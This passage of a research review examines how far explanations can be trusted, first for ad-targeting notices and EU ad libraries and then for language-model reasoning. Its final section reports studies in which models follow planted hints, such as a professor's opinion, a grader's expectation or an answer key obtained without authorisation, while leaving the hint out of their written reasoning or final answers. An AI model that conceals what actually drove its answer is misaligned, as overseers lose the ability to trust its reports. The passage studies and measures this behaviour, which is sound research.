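Unlike a browsing record, AdFisher also provided evidence that a listed interest affected which ads appeared. All the users in one experiment visited a dating website, which made Google list "Dating & Personals" on their settings pages. Half of them then removed it. An ad headed "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times to those who had kept the interest and 78 times to those who had removed it. A repeat with different dating sites found no significant difference overall, but a separate test that counted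 only ads with dating-related words found a drop from 109 to 34. The listed interest therefore influenced which ads a group received, although this does not prove that it was the reason for any particular ad.

### Records from the platform itself

Simulated users have short, artificial histories. Auditors have no record of real users' longer histories, but platforms keep records that people can often request. Wei and colleagues (2020) used the targeting criteria in 231 people's Twitter data files.

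With such files, researchers can study ads without the advertisers' cooperation. They do not have to buy the ads themselves or infer the targeting from who received them, as Gkiouzepi and colleagues did on Facebook. If a file lists five criteria for an ad and the notice gives only one, the company's own records show that the notice is incomplete.

Agreement between the file and the notice is weaker evidence because the platform produces both, perhaps from the same database, so both could leave out the same criterion. A list of targeting criteria also does not explain ad delivery.

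Test accounts can show how reliable some of these records are. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) examined the files that TikTok, Instagram and YouTube provide under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU law that entitles people to a copy of their personal data. The researchers ran nearly thirty sessions on each platform in late 2024. Their automated accounts watched 20 to 25 short videos per session and liked some at random, while the researchers logged all traffic between the browser and the platform. They then compared their logs with the files.

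TikTok's file contained every video watched and every like. YouTube's contained 99.5% of the recorded activity. Instagram's left out the videos watched in its Reels feed, although it included likes given to those same videos. A file can also lose entries over time. In two YouTube files for the same account, 12% of the entries in the earlier one were missing from the later one, and nearly 62% of the missing entries were ads. An auditor who relied on the later file might wrongly conclude that the user had never seen those ads.

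None of the three platforms included ad targeting criteria, so researchers could not have repeated the Twitter study with these files. Instagram came closest, listing advertisers that had used data about the person's activity or profile to reach them, and whether each had used a customer list, earlier contact with the person or a visit to a shop.

The comparison also covered only the accounts' activity. A file could list every like correctly and still be wrong about the targeting criteria an advertiser chose. To test this, researchers could buy ads aimed at volunteers, as Andreou and colleagues did, and check whether the volunteers' files list the criteria the researchers selected.

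### Findings that expire

Platforms change constantly, so an audit may soon be out of date. In May 2014, an AdFisher experiment found that Google showed ads for a career-coaching service offering "$200k+" jobs far more often to simulated men than to simulated women. By July, appearances of these ads had dropped from 2,170 to 48, too few to establish a difference between the sexes.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to reproduce two earlier studies of what influences TikTok's recommendations. They used Mousavi and colleagues' method for measuring video similarity but did not retest TikTok's explanations, so their study does not show whether TikTok still cites comments that users never wrote.

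The replication took about nine person-months. The earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced recommendations most, but when Mosnar and colleagues ran their accounts in January and February 2025, the time spent watching a video had the strongest effect. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had an average similarity of 10%, measured by shared hashtags, down from 35% in one of the earlier studies.

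TikTok may have changed its software, but some of the original findings may also have been wrong. Mosnar and colleagues note that test accounts in the earlier work sometimes watched the videos they were supposed to like for less time than other videos. The earlier researchers also hadn't released the videos their accounts received, so nobody could recalculate the results or distinguish a change in the software from a change in the available videos.

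The results also depended on how similarity was measured. Accounts in different countries had far less similar feeds than accounts in the United States under a strict measure of shared hashtags, but the gap was much smaller under a looser measure that counted any matching hashtag.

The finding about comments still holds for the period in which Mousavi and colleagues collected their data, because later changes to the platform don't make a false explanation true. The 34% figure is more likely to go out of date. A new version of the software could raise it or eliminate it, and only repeating the audit would show which.

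### Accounts that are not quite users

TikTok banned five of the replication's accounts near the end of the experiment and another 15 afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the study there. The researchers used servers to make each account appear to be in a particular country, but some of the servers were actually elsewhere, which may have helped TikTok detect the accounts. A platform may also treat an account it suspects is automated differently without banning it, and the audit would then examine a service that ordinary users do not receive.

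Mosnar and colleagues therefore requested their accounts' data from TikTok. The viewing history matched their own record almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared normally. This conflicts with the perfect record of likes that Karnam and colleagues found a few months earlier, also using a desktop browser. Karnam and colleagues used only one test account per platform, so TikTok may have handled that account differently, or it may have changed the website between the two studies.

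If TikTok fails to register a test account's likes, an audit can misjudge explanations that cite or omit them. Suppose the account likes cooking videos on the website and TikTok later cites those likes. The explanation is consistent with the auditor's log, but if TikTok never registered the likes, they cannot have caused the recommendation. An explanation that leaves out the likes might look incomplete even though they had no effect. The finding about comments does not have this problem, because a failure to record actions cannot produce a comment that the account never made.

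More realistic accounts could help answer questions that nearly inactive ones cannot. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) had language models operate 1,120 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) for 24 days after the 2024 US election. Each model followed one of 14 invented personas, based on census and political survey data, and decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. For each persona, the researchers randomly assigned 80 accounts to a baseline profile or to one with a different age, gender or location. The behavioural instructions were the same across these profiles, so the researchers could attribute systematic differences in the feeds to the changed detail.

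Morosini and colleagues studied the feeds and did not test any explanations, but researchers could use the same design to test an explanation that cites a user's age. They would have to test different kinds of user separately. Changing a profile detail had almost no effect on average across all the personas, but individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, some in opposite directions. An explanation that cites age could therefore be correct for one user and false for another, even if both are the same age and see the same post.

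## Ad explanations under the EU's Digital Services Act

Facebook introduced its ad notices in 2014 and decided for itself what to put in them. Since February 2024, the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law, has required online platforms to explain their ads to users. The largest platforms must also publish an ad library, a searchable record of the ads they have run. Auditors can therefore compare a platform's explanation of an ad with its library entry for the same ad. In *A Year Under the DSA*, Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Meta, Google and X and found many disagreements. They also ran two experiments on YouTube, which Google owns, and bought an ad campaign for one of them.

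### What the law requires

Article 26 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to ensure users can tell that an ad is an ad, on whose behalf it is shown, and who paid for it if that is someone else. Users must also get "meaningful information" about "the main parameters used to determine the recipient" and, where applicable, about how to change them. *Recital 68*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that users should get "meaningful explanations of the logic used", including the main criteria if the platform profiled them. Courts can use recitals to interpret the articles, but recitals impose no duties of their own.

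Article 39 requires any platform or search engine that reaches about 45 million people in the EU each month, or 10% of the population, to keep an ad library. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which services qualify. Its list includes Meta, Google, X and TikTok, and it added ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to Prighter's copy of Article 39, people must be able to search a library by several criteria at once and query it with their own software. The platform must keep each ad in the library until a year after last showing it.

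A library entry must also state whether the ad was aimed at particular groups and, if so, the main parameters used to include or exclude people. In 2018, Facebook's notices never mentioned exclusions, and the people an advertiser excludes never receive a notice. A library could show these exclusions to anyone who looked up the ad.

Both articles require only the "main" parameters, so an incomplete notice can be lawful. Their wording differs on ad delivery. The phrase "used to determine the recipient" in Article 26 is broad enough to cover the platform's own choices. Article 39 refers to the intended audience, which sounds more like the advertiser's selection, but under Recital 95, libraries should also include delivery criteria.

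### How much the notices disclose

Benzaamia and colleagues obtained 48,511 notices from Who Targets Me, a browser extension that volunteers install to record their ads. All the volunteers were in Germany. Facebook accounted for 38,011 of the notices, some from as early as September 2017. To compare the platforms, the researchers sampled 500 notices a month from each between September 2024 and March 2025, for a total of 3,500 per platform.

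A notice can contain several statements, such as one about age and another about location. The researchers used software to look for characteristic phrases in each statement and score three things:

- **Detail:** whether it gave a value, such as "aged 18–24", or only a category, such as "your age".
- **Attribution:** whether the advertiser or the platform chose the criterion.
- **Data source:** whether the information came from, for example, the user's profile, their activity on the platform, tracking on other websites, or a list the advertiser uploaded.

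| Platform | Statements that gave values | Who chose the criterion | Statements that gave a data source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 98.6% | Separate sections for the advertiser and the platform | 84% (of the half that the researchers could score) |
| Instagram | 99.6% | Advertiser 56%, platform 33% | 72% |
| X | 76.8% | Advertiser 89%, platform 0% | About 15% |
| YouTube | 1.1% | Platform 11%, unstated 84% | About 15% |

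YouTube typically offered reasons such as "Google's estimation of your interests", sometimes next to one or two nearly identical sentences. X told some users that they were "part of or similar to" an advertiser's audience, an explanation that did not reveal whether the advertiser had their contact details. When an advertiser used an uploaded customer list, Facebook, Instagram and X still did not disclose whether it had used an email address or a phone number. Andreou and colleagues had found the same omission on Facebook in 2018.

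The researchers considered Instagram's notices the best overall, but these scores measure how a notice is worded, not whether it is true. For example, "aged 18–24" is more precise than "your age", but it is false if the advertiser never selected that range, and "your age" may still be correct. The researchers treated accuracy as a separate requirement, defining an accurate notice as one that includes every reason that materially contributed to the ad's delivery and leaves out any attribute that had no influence.

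### The same searches with different settings

The researchers tested YouTube first because its notices were so repetitive that they doubted whether Google generated them for each ad. An earlier study by Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal had also found that YouTube's notices could fail to disclose that an advertiser had chosen to place an ad on specific videos.

The researchers created four new user profiles. One was not signed in to Google. Another was signed in with ad personalization off, and a third had personalization on but its YouTube search history off. The last had both settings on. The researchers ran the same kinds of searches from each profile, such as "Rent a car" and "Online Banking", and collected the ads and notices that followed.

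Search terms suited this test because the researchers could use them to trigger the same ads on every profile. If they had tested interests instead, an interest missing from a notice might only have meant that the profile lacked it. Across 60 searches, 11 ads reached all four profiles, with the same advertiser, campaign and web address each time. YouTube consistently gave search terms as a reason to the profile with both settings on, but gave the other three only the time of day and their general location.

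YouTube's explanation of an ad can therefore depend on the user's settings even when the ad and the searches are the same. Benzaamia and colleagues think that YouTube used the searches each time but disclosed this selectively. If so, the omission affects the people most likely to object to this use of their searches, those who have switched off personalization. They might reasonably believe that their searches no longer affect their ads, and the notice would support that belief.

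However, the researchers did not buy these ads, so they did not know what the advertisers had selected. A car rental company might have targeted people who searched for rental cars and, separately, everyone in the area at a certain time of day. The profile with both settings on could then have been shown the ad because of its search and the other three because of their location, and all four notices could be correct. Alternatively, YouTube may cite search terms to anyone with search history switched on, whether or not the search led to the ad.

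A fifth profile that searched only for unrelated things would have helped. If it had never received the 11 ads, it would be likely that the other four profiles received them partly because of their searches. Buying a campaign that required a search term would be an even better test, because any notice that omitted the term would be incomplete.

### A campaign with one setting

For their other experiment, the researchers did buy an ad, a YouTube campaign for users in France. They selected only the location, which Google requires, and left age, gender, interests, keywords, devices and languages unrestricted, but they let Google's software choose which kinds of people to show the ad to.

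Google's ad library listed three targeting parameters as the advertiser's choices for this campaign: "Geographical location", "Demographical information" and "Contextual signals". The researchers had chosen only one of them, so the entry was false.

This is the strongest of the paper's accuracy tests because it has ground truth. It shows that the library can be wrong, but one campaign is not enough to show how often. The error rate matters because regulators might use the library to investigate an advertiser. If a job ad reached mostly men, an entry like this could make it look as though the employer had selected people by gender when Google's software had done so.

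The experiment does not establish whether Google's software used demographic and contextual information. If it did, Google attributed its own choices to the advertiser; otherwise, the library listed parameters that played no part. Perhaps Google lists demographics for every campaign because every campaign has an age setting, even if it is "all ages". Facebook seems to have had a similar problem in 2018, when its notices suggested a location even though the researchers had left that setting blank. Repeating the French campaign with the optimization off would help distinguish these possibilities, because any extra parameters that remained probably would not come from the optimization.

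The researchers wanted to run the same experiment on X, but X took months to process their application to advertise and did not approve it before the study ended.

### Comparing notices with ad libraries

Benzaamia and colleagues also matched individual notices to library entries for the same ads. They counted a mismatch whenever a notice mentioned a type of targeting that the entry did not. They did not count types that appeared only in the entry, because a personalized notice may correctly give only the reasons that apply to one user.

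The percentages below are the share of mentions in users' notices that were missing from the library. Meta's overall rate is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Type of targeting in the notice | Google | X | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and activity | 42% of 79 | 68% of 257 | 100% of 422 |
| Uploaded customer list | 0% of 1 | 93% of 440 | 100% of 5 |
| Similarity to an existing audience | 100% of 41 | 99% of 432 | 100% of 15 |
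| Earlier contact with the advertiser | No mentions | 68% of 84 | 100% of 11 |
| Time of day | 100% of 131 | No mentions | No mentions |
| Content near the ad | No mentions | 0% of 9 | No mentions |
| Age, gender and other demographics | No mentions | 0.4% of 1,064 | 0% of 580 |
| Location | 0% of 189 | 0% of 1,427 | 0% of 565 |
| **All mentions** | **46.5%** | **28.9%** | **28.3%** |

The overall rates are hard to compare because they depend heavily on which types of targeting each library has fields for. Google's library has no field for time of day or similarity to an existing audience. These two types account for 172 of its 205 missing mentions, and without them its rate would be about 12%. Meta's library has fields only for age, gender and location. It never omitted any of these when it should have listed them, but it omits all other targeting by design.

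X's library has the opposite problem. It publishes detailed lists of terms without labels, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The researchers had to sort the terms themselves. They treated hashtags as keywords, took account names to mean that the advertiser wanted people similar to those accounts' followers, and looked up interests in X's documentation for advertisers. If they misclassified an interest as a keyword, they would have counted it as missing even though it was listed. Sorting errors could account for some of X's 68% rate for interests.

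But sorting errors do not explain every mismatch on X. One user's notice listed an interest in data centers as the reason for an ad, while the library listed "laptop computers" and "desktop". In another case, the notice listed "luxury", while the library listed luxury cruises, Louis Vuitton and Gucci.

When a notice and a library entry give conflicting information about the same fact, at least one must be wrong. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not know what these advertisers had selected. The two accounts may also describe different steps. Perhaps the advertiser selected laptops and X's software extended the audience to people interested in data centers. Both accounts could then be partly true, but the notice's statement that the advertiser wanted people interested in data centers would be false.

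All 580 of Meta's notices matched the library on age and gender, but this does not prove much either because, as with Twitter's data files, one company produced both records. In 17% of the matched Instagram ads, the library gave a more specific location than the notice, such as the city of Bielefeld when the notice gave only Germany. The researchers did not consider this a problem, but it leaves users less informed, because targeting one city is a much narrower choice than targeting a country.

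The matched ads may not be typical. No platform provided a simple way to get from an ad to its library entry, and the researchers could identify a unique entry for only 189 YouTube ads, about 6% of their sample. On X they matched 1,458 ads. Among ads with valid identification numbers, they could not find 170 of 351 from Facebook or 39 of 438 from Instagram in Meta's library. They searched within a year of the ads' appearance, so the entries should not have expired, and the researchers could not determine why the entries were missing.

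Benzaamia and colleagues conclude that non-compliance with Article 39 is widespread. The French campaign is good evidence of inaccuracy, and Meta's omission of interests is hard to reconcile with a duty to publish the main parameters. The overall mismatch rates are weaker evidence of a breach, since some missing details, such as the time of day, might not count as main parameters.

### How Facebook's notices changed

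Between 2017 and 2019, before the DSA, Facebook's ad explanations mostly listed the advertiser's choices of age, gender, location, language and interests, often with exact values. Some also mentioned customer lists, without describing the data behind them.

From 2019, Facebook added more kinds of information to the notices, including the user's employer and education, interactions with an advertiser's page, use of its app, and videos watched. The notices also became less clear, because a phrase such as "based on activity such as liking pages or clicking on ads" could refer to an audience the advertiser selected or to Facebook's judgement of who would respond.

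Around 2023, Facebook split the notices into two parts. One lists the advertiser's choices, and the other contains the topic summaries that Pavón announced, such as "You have interacted with ads about travel". The split made it easier to see which choices were the advertiser's. According to the researchers, the notices also became less detailed, because Facebook removed values such as employers and schools and stopped specifying where data came from.

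The evidence for the loss of detail is mixed. The researchers' inventory includes employer and school fields up to 2025, although fields about friends' likes and page connections end in 2022. In their scoring, statements about interests and demographics gave specific values throughout the period. The dates are approximate because changes to Facebook's website sometimes interrupted the data collection, and new features may have reached German users later than others.

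These records cannot show whether the notices became more accurate. The researchers did not buy Facebook ads, so they could not check whether Facebook still omitted most of an advertiser's criteria, as it had in 2018.

### When software picks the audience

Advertisers now rely more on platforms to choose who sees their ads. *Why Am I Still Seeing This?*, a 2024 study by Jane Castleman and Aleksandra Korolova, attributes this shift at Meta partly to Apple's privacy rules, which limited the data Meta could get from advertisers. Meta also settled US civil rights cases about job and housing ads, and it removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024. Advertisers can instead let Meta's Advantage+ tool choose their audience. The tool also draws on the behaviour of similar users.

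Castleman and Korolova asked whether Facebook's ad settings and notices still worked under this system. Facebook promised that users who marked "See less" for a topic would get fewer ads about it and that advertisers could no longer target them by an interest in it.

In early 2024, the researchers recruited 201 US Facebook users and assigned 110 to the topic of parenting and 91 to body weight control. Participants submitted up to 22 ads each, with their notices, in three rounds about a week apart. After the first round, the researchers randomly chose half of each group to mark "See less" for their topic. They scored each ad 1 if it was related to the topic, 0.5 if somewhat related and 0 if unrelated.

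Many participants saw no relevant ads at first, including 79 of the 91 in the weight group. The researchers asked these people to visit the websites of advertisers such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, which used Meta's tracking software. This gave Meta a reason to show them relevant ads, whether or not they had used the setting.

For parenting, the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.19 among people who had not used "See less" and fell from 0.16 to 0.14 among those who had. For weight, it rose from 0.03 to 0.16 without the setting and from 0.04 to 0.11 with it. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, even at the study's lenient 10% threshold.

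The researchers' conclusion that "See less" is ineffective goes further than their results. Both topics showed a difference in the direction Facebook had promised, and only 46 people in the parenting group and 28 in the weight group used the setting. A study this small could easily miss a moderate benefit. The results do suggest that the setting falls far short of stopping these ads. There was also some evidence that the setting worked less well on parenting ads for women aged 25 to 45 than for other participants, but this result only just met the 10% significance threshold after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

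The notices for the ads that still appeared were rarely helpful. Most notices for the 222 relevant ads from the final round were generic and gave only details such as age, gender, language and a location in the United States. "See less" blocks advertisers from selecting an interest, but if Meta's software finds the audience instead, there may be no selected interest to block or to put in the notice.

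Castleman and Korolova looked for further signs of this in ads that were useful only in a particular area, such as ads for local events or homes for sale. They expected the explanations to mention a local area or some activity that had led the advertiser to the user. But 67% were generic, 17% mentioned an interest, and 16% mentioned activity, such as a visit to the advertiser's website.

AI targeting could produce this pattern. A local business might select the whole United States and let the software learn that only people nearby respond. But the researchers could not see the advertisers' settings, so they acknowledge that they cannot reliably identify the cause. The Bielefeld example from Instagram suggests another possible cause, that Meta replaces the city an advertiser selected with the name of the country. Those ads ran in Germany later in the decade, so they do not show that Meta did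 this in the explanations the American participants saw, but an auditor would have to rule it out before attributing the pattern to AI targeting.

### Why the advertiser's settings are not enough

Suppose a gym in Saarbrücken selects all adults in Germany as the audience for an ad and lets Meta's software find likely customers. The software shows the ad mainly to people near the gym who have recently visited fitness websites. If the notice states that the gym wants to reach adults in Germany, it describes the gym's selection correctly and completely. An auditor who had bought the ad and compared the notice with the settings, as Andreou and colleagues did in 2018, would find nothing wrong.

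Yet tens of millions of people match that selection, and almost none of them will see the ad. The notice leaves out everything that distinguishes those who do from the rest.

An auditor who buys an ad still has ground truth about the advertiser's settings. As in the French campaign, this is enough to catch a notice or library entry that attributes the wrong choices to the advertiser. But the auditor no longer learns most of the causes behind the ad's delivery. Benzaamia and colleagues note that even Google's advertisers may not know all the attributes its software uses to refine an audience.

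In a recital to *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which covers political advertising, EU legislators acknowledge that delivery algorithms can have effects that differ from what a sponsor intended.

Auditors have to run experiments to learn about delivery. They could buy the gym's broad campaign and create many test accounts in the same city. A random half of the accounts would visit fitness websites, and the rest would visit unrelated sites. If the fitness half received the ad much more often, the visits would be a cause of delivery that notices listing only age and country omit. The same experiment could test a notice that cites fitness activity. If the visits made no difference, the auditors would have reason to doubt that explanation.

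As in the AdFisher experiments, the result would apply to the group, not to any one account. It would also hold only under the conditions of the test, because rival advertisers' bids change constantly and the software keeps learning from people who respond. An auditor can look up the exact targeting setting but can only estimate the causes of delivery.

Auditors could therefore test the notices and library entries together. They could run two campaigns that are identical except that only one uses optimization, then compare the notices, library entries and recipients. If the recipients differed but the notices and library entries did not, both would be leaving out the software's effect on who saw the ad.

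### Enforcement on ad libraries

The Commission has so far concentrated on what ad libraries contain and whether people can use them. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists three breaches behind the fine. One was that X's ad library was too opaque and unreliable for researchers to examine possible threats, and the others concerned X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to public data.

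X then submitted a plan to improve the library's search features and response times, publish more information about ads, and let researchers query the library with their own software. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the proposed changes only partly adequate and the whole plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission still accepted the plan in July 2026 after clarifying several points, according to its *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them.

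X is also challenging the fine in court. In September 2026 the United States backed the challenge, and the EU replied that it was ready to defend its decision, as ABC News reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on the same day it fined X. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*, TikTok agreed to show each ad as it appears in users' feeds, including its links, and to update the library within 24 hours. It also agreed to publish the advertiser's targeting criteria and the number of people each ad reached, by gender, age group and country.

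Those two kinds of information could help auditors study delivery. If an advertiser selected all adults but 90% of the people reached were men, the difference would suggest that something after the advertiser's selection had shaped the audience. It would not identify the cause, since men may use the app more or cost less to reach.

MediaPost's *EU TikTok ordered to add search ad filters* reported that TikTok had between two and 12 months to carry out the commitments, depending on the measure. Counted from the decision, the last deadline falls in December 2026. The commitments will bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok's commitments under DSA published in EU's Official Journal* (2026).

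Better access will make ad libraries easier to audit, but their entries could still be wrong. Google's library was already public when it wrongly listed two extra parameters for the researchers' French campaign. Finding such errors requires placing ads with known settings and checking their entries. The audit of X's changes and independent research on TikTok's new targeting data could both include this test.

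Several companies have tried to delay publishing information about their advertisers while they contest the Commission's decision to put them on its list. Amazon initially won a delay, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned it. Peers reports that courts also rejected requests from Pornhub and XVideos.

In its most recent action on advertising, on 3 December 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam ads. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) focuses on how Meta assessed and reduced that risk. Meta can still respond before any final decision. The finding does not concern Meta's ad library, which omits interests and customer lists.

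## Planted hints and edited prompts in language models

Language models have no advertiser's settings to check an explanation against, so auditors often plant a cause by changing the prompt. They could ask the malaria question with and without the sentence "I think it's malaria." If adding the sentence changes the answer from typhoid to malaria, it influenced the model, and a complete explanation would mention it.

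### Hints that point to a wrong answer

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts from a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In some prompts, the positions of the answers in the worked examples followed a pattern, and in others an authority figure endorsed an answer. These features shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations did not mention them.

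In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test with six types of hint to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's written reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it.

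Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are available to download. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science problems. For each question, Young picked one of the three wrong answers at random and made every hint point to it. The test then had four steps:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
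2. Ask it again with a hint.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changed to the one it pointed to.
4. In those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Each model saw each question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The share of answers that the hints changed ranged from 20% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45% for Qwen3.5-27B. The five types that added text to the prompt influenced 10,276 answers.

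Young judged the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, Young searched for telltale phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three other models. The table gives the share of influenced answers in which each method found an acknowledgment of the hint.

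| Hint | What the model was told | Claude judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
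| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer by unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The sixth hint reordered the options so that the target was always option A. Young left it out of this comparison because it influenced only 186 answers and contained no text for a phrase search to find.

The two methods' results differ most for the hint that cites a professor's opinion. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment because the reasoning mentions the professor. The Claude judge may not, because the model presents the answer as the result of its own calculation. The gap between the phrase search's 97.3% and the judge's 53.9% suggests that models often mentioned the professor without attributing their answer to the professor's opinion.

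Young concluded that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. The Claude judge's results support this, with the lowest acknowledgment rates for the consistency and professor hints. But the phrase search found the highest rate for the professor hint. Young did not have people label a sample of the reasoning, so the study has no independent check on which method is more accurate.

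### Whether newer models mention more

The 12 models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints overall, according to the Claude judge. Differences between the tests could account for most of the apparent improvement on the 25% and 39% of a year earlier. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, acknowledged 39% in the earlier one and 74.8% in Young's, or 94.8% by phrase search and panel. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the company may have updated the model.

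Comparisons within Young's study are more useful, because every model received the same hints and the same judge scored them all. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, scored 89.9%, 15 points above DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, while the older QwQ-32B from the same family scored 56.3%. In both comparisons, the gap between influence and mention was smaller in the newer model.

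Two pairs are weak evidence of a trend, and even these comparisons are imperfect because a model's overall rate depends on which hints influenced it. A model that mostly followed the hint about unauthorized access, which models tend to acknowledge, would score better than one that mostly followed the claim about an earlier conversation. A model's rate on a particular hint could also be far below its average. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's downloadable model, scored 84.9% overall but 16.7% on the consistency hint. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

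Young tested no Claude models, so the study does not show whether Claude's rate has risen from 25%. The newest models tested date from early 2026 and are weaker than the leading models at the end of that year. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, though recent, had the lowest score, acknowledging only 39.7% of the hints that swayed it.

All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, which may also have affected how often models acknowledged them. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of misleading hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, a test that uses only misleading hints will overestimate how often they acknowledge helpful ones. The difference could arise because a misleading hint conflicts with the rest of the model's reasoning, giving the model something to discuss.

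Many users see only the final answer. Young searched for hint-related keywords and found them in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the difference as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have contained little else. The result shows that someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint, but it doesn't show how the models would have replied if the user had asked why they chose that answer.

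### Changing one ordinary word

Few real prompts contain a leaked answer key. Atanasova and colleagues (2023) devised a test that works with ordinary text. They inserted a word into a question and counted the model's explanation as unfaithful if the insertion changed the answer but the explanation did not contain the word.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and asked whether the man was outdoors. The model assigned a probability of 99.8% to the answer that the description did not settle this. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it assigned 93.8% to the answer that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and did not mention the colour.

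That explanation gives readers no reason to suspect that the word "greyish" affected the answer. The man was also sweeping the ground in the original version, for which the model gave a different answer. In another case, the model had to judge whether a teacher warning her students to be quiet was trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed its answer to "contradiction", and this time the explanation included the inserted word.

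Siegel and colleagues ran the test on 75 models from 13 families. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions from three sets about common sense and logical inference, then kept the 5% of edits that a language model judged most natural, which left 20,000 per set. Most of these edits had little effect. In one set, where the task was to spot which of two sentences violated common sense, only 1.4% of the edits changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer.

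An auditor can choose edits that matter more to users. Siegel and colleagues describe work that compared pairs of inputs in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Across eight models, the work found influences that the models' explanations left out. These included familiar biases, such as gender, race and religion, and less expected influences, such as fluency in Spanish and how formally the person wrote.

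Software can easily check whether an explanation mentions a word by searching for the word and its variants, but it will miss a paraphrase, such as "the dull colour of the building". Siegel and colleagues point to an alternative in a 2025 paper by Matton and colleagues, who used another language model to make the assessment. Young's results show that replacing a word search with a model's judgement can change the score a great deal.

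### Correlating influence with mention

These tests examine the explanation only when the edit changed the answer, so a model that repeats the entire question in every explanation will always mention the edit and get a perfect score. Its explanations would be useless because they wouldn't show which parts of the question affected the answer.

Siegel and colleagues closed the loophole by also counting mentions of edits that had no effect. Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an edit had an effect and whether the model mentioned it. CCT stands for Correlational Counterfactual Test, and phi is the usual name for a correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

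Suppose an auditor makes 200 edits with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Did not change it | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| **Total** | **26** | **174** | **200** |

The model mentioned 10 of the 40 edits that influenced it, or 25%. It also mentioned 16 of the 160 that did not, or 10%. To calculate the correlation, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the two cells where they disagree, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals:

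Phi-CCT = (10 × 144 − 30 × 16) / √(40 × 160 × 26 × 174) = 960 / 5,381 ≈ 0.18

A score of 1 would require the model to mention all 40 influential edits and none of the others. A score of 0 means that a mention does not indicate whether an edit mattered.

Now suppose the model mentions 90% of edits regardless of their effect. It mentions 36 of the 40 and 144 of the 160. The numerator becomes 36 × 16 − 4 × 144, which is zero, so the model scores zero, although a test that looked only at influential edits would give it 90%. If the model mentions every edit, its mentions don't vary, and the formula gives zero divided by zero, which the researchers treat as a score of zero. They also prove that no model can have an expected score above zero if its mentions are statistically independent of influence.

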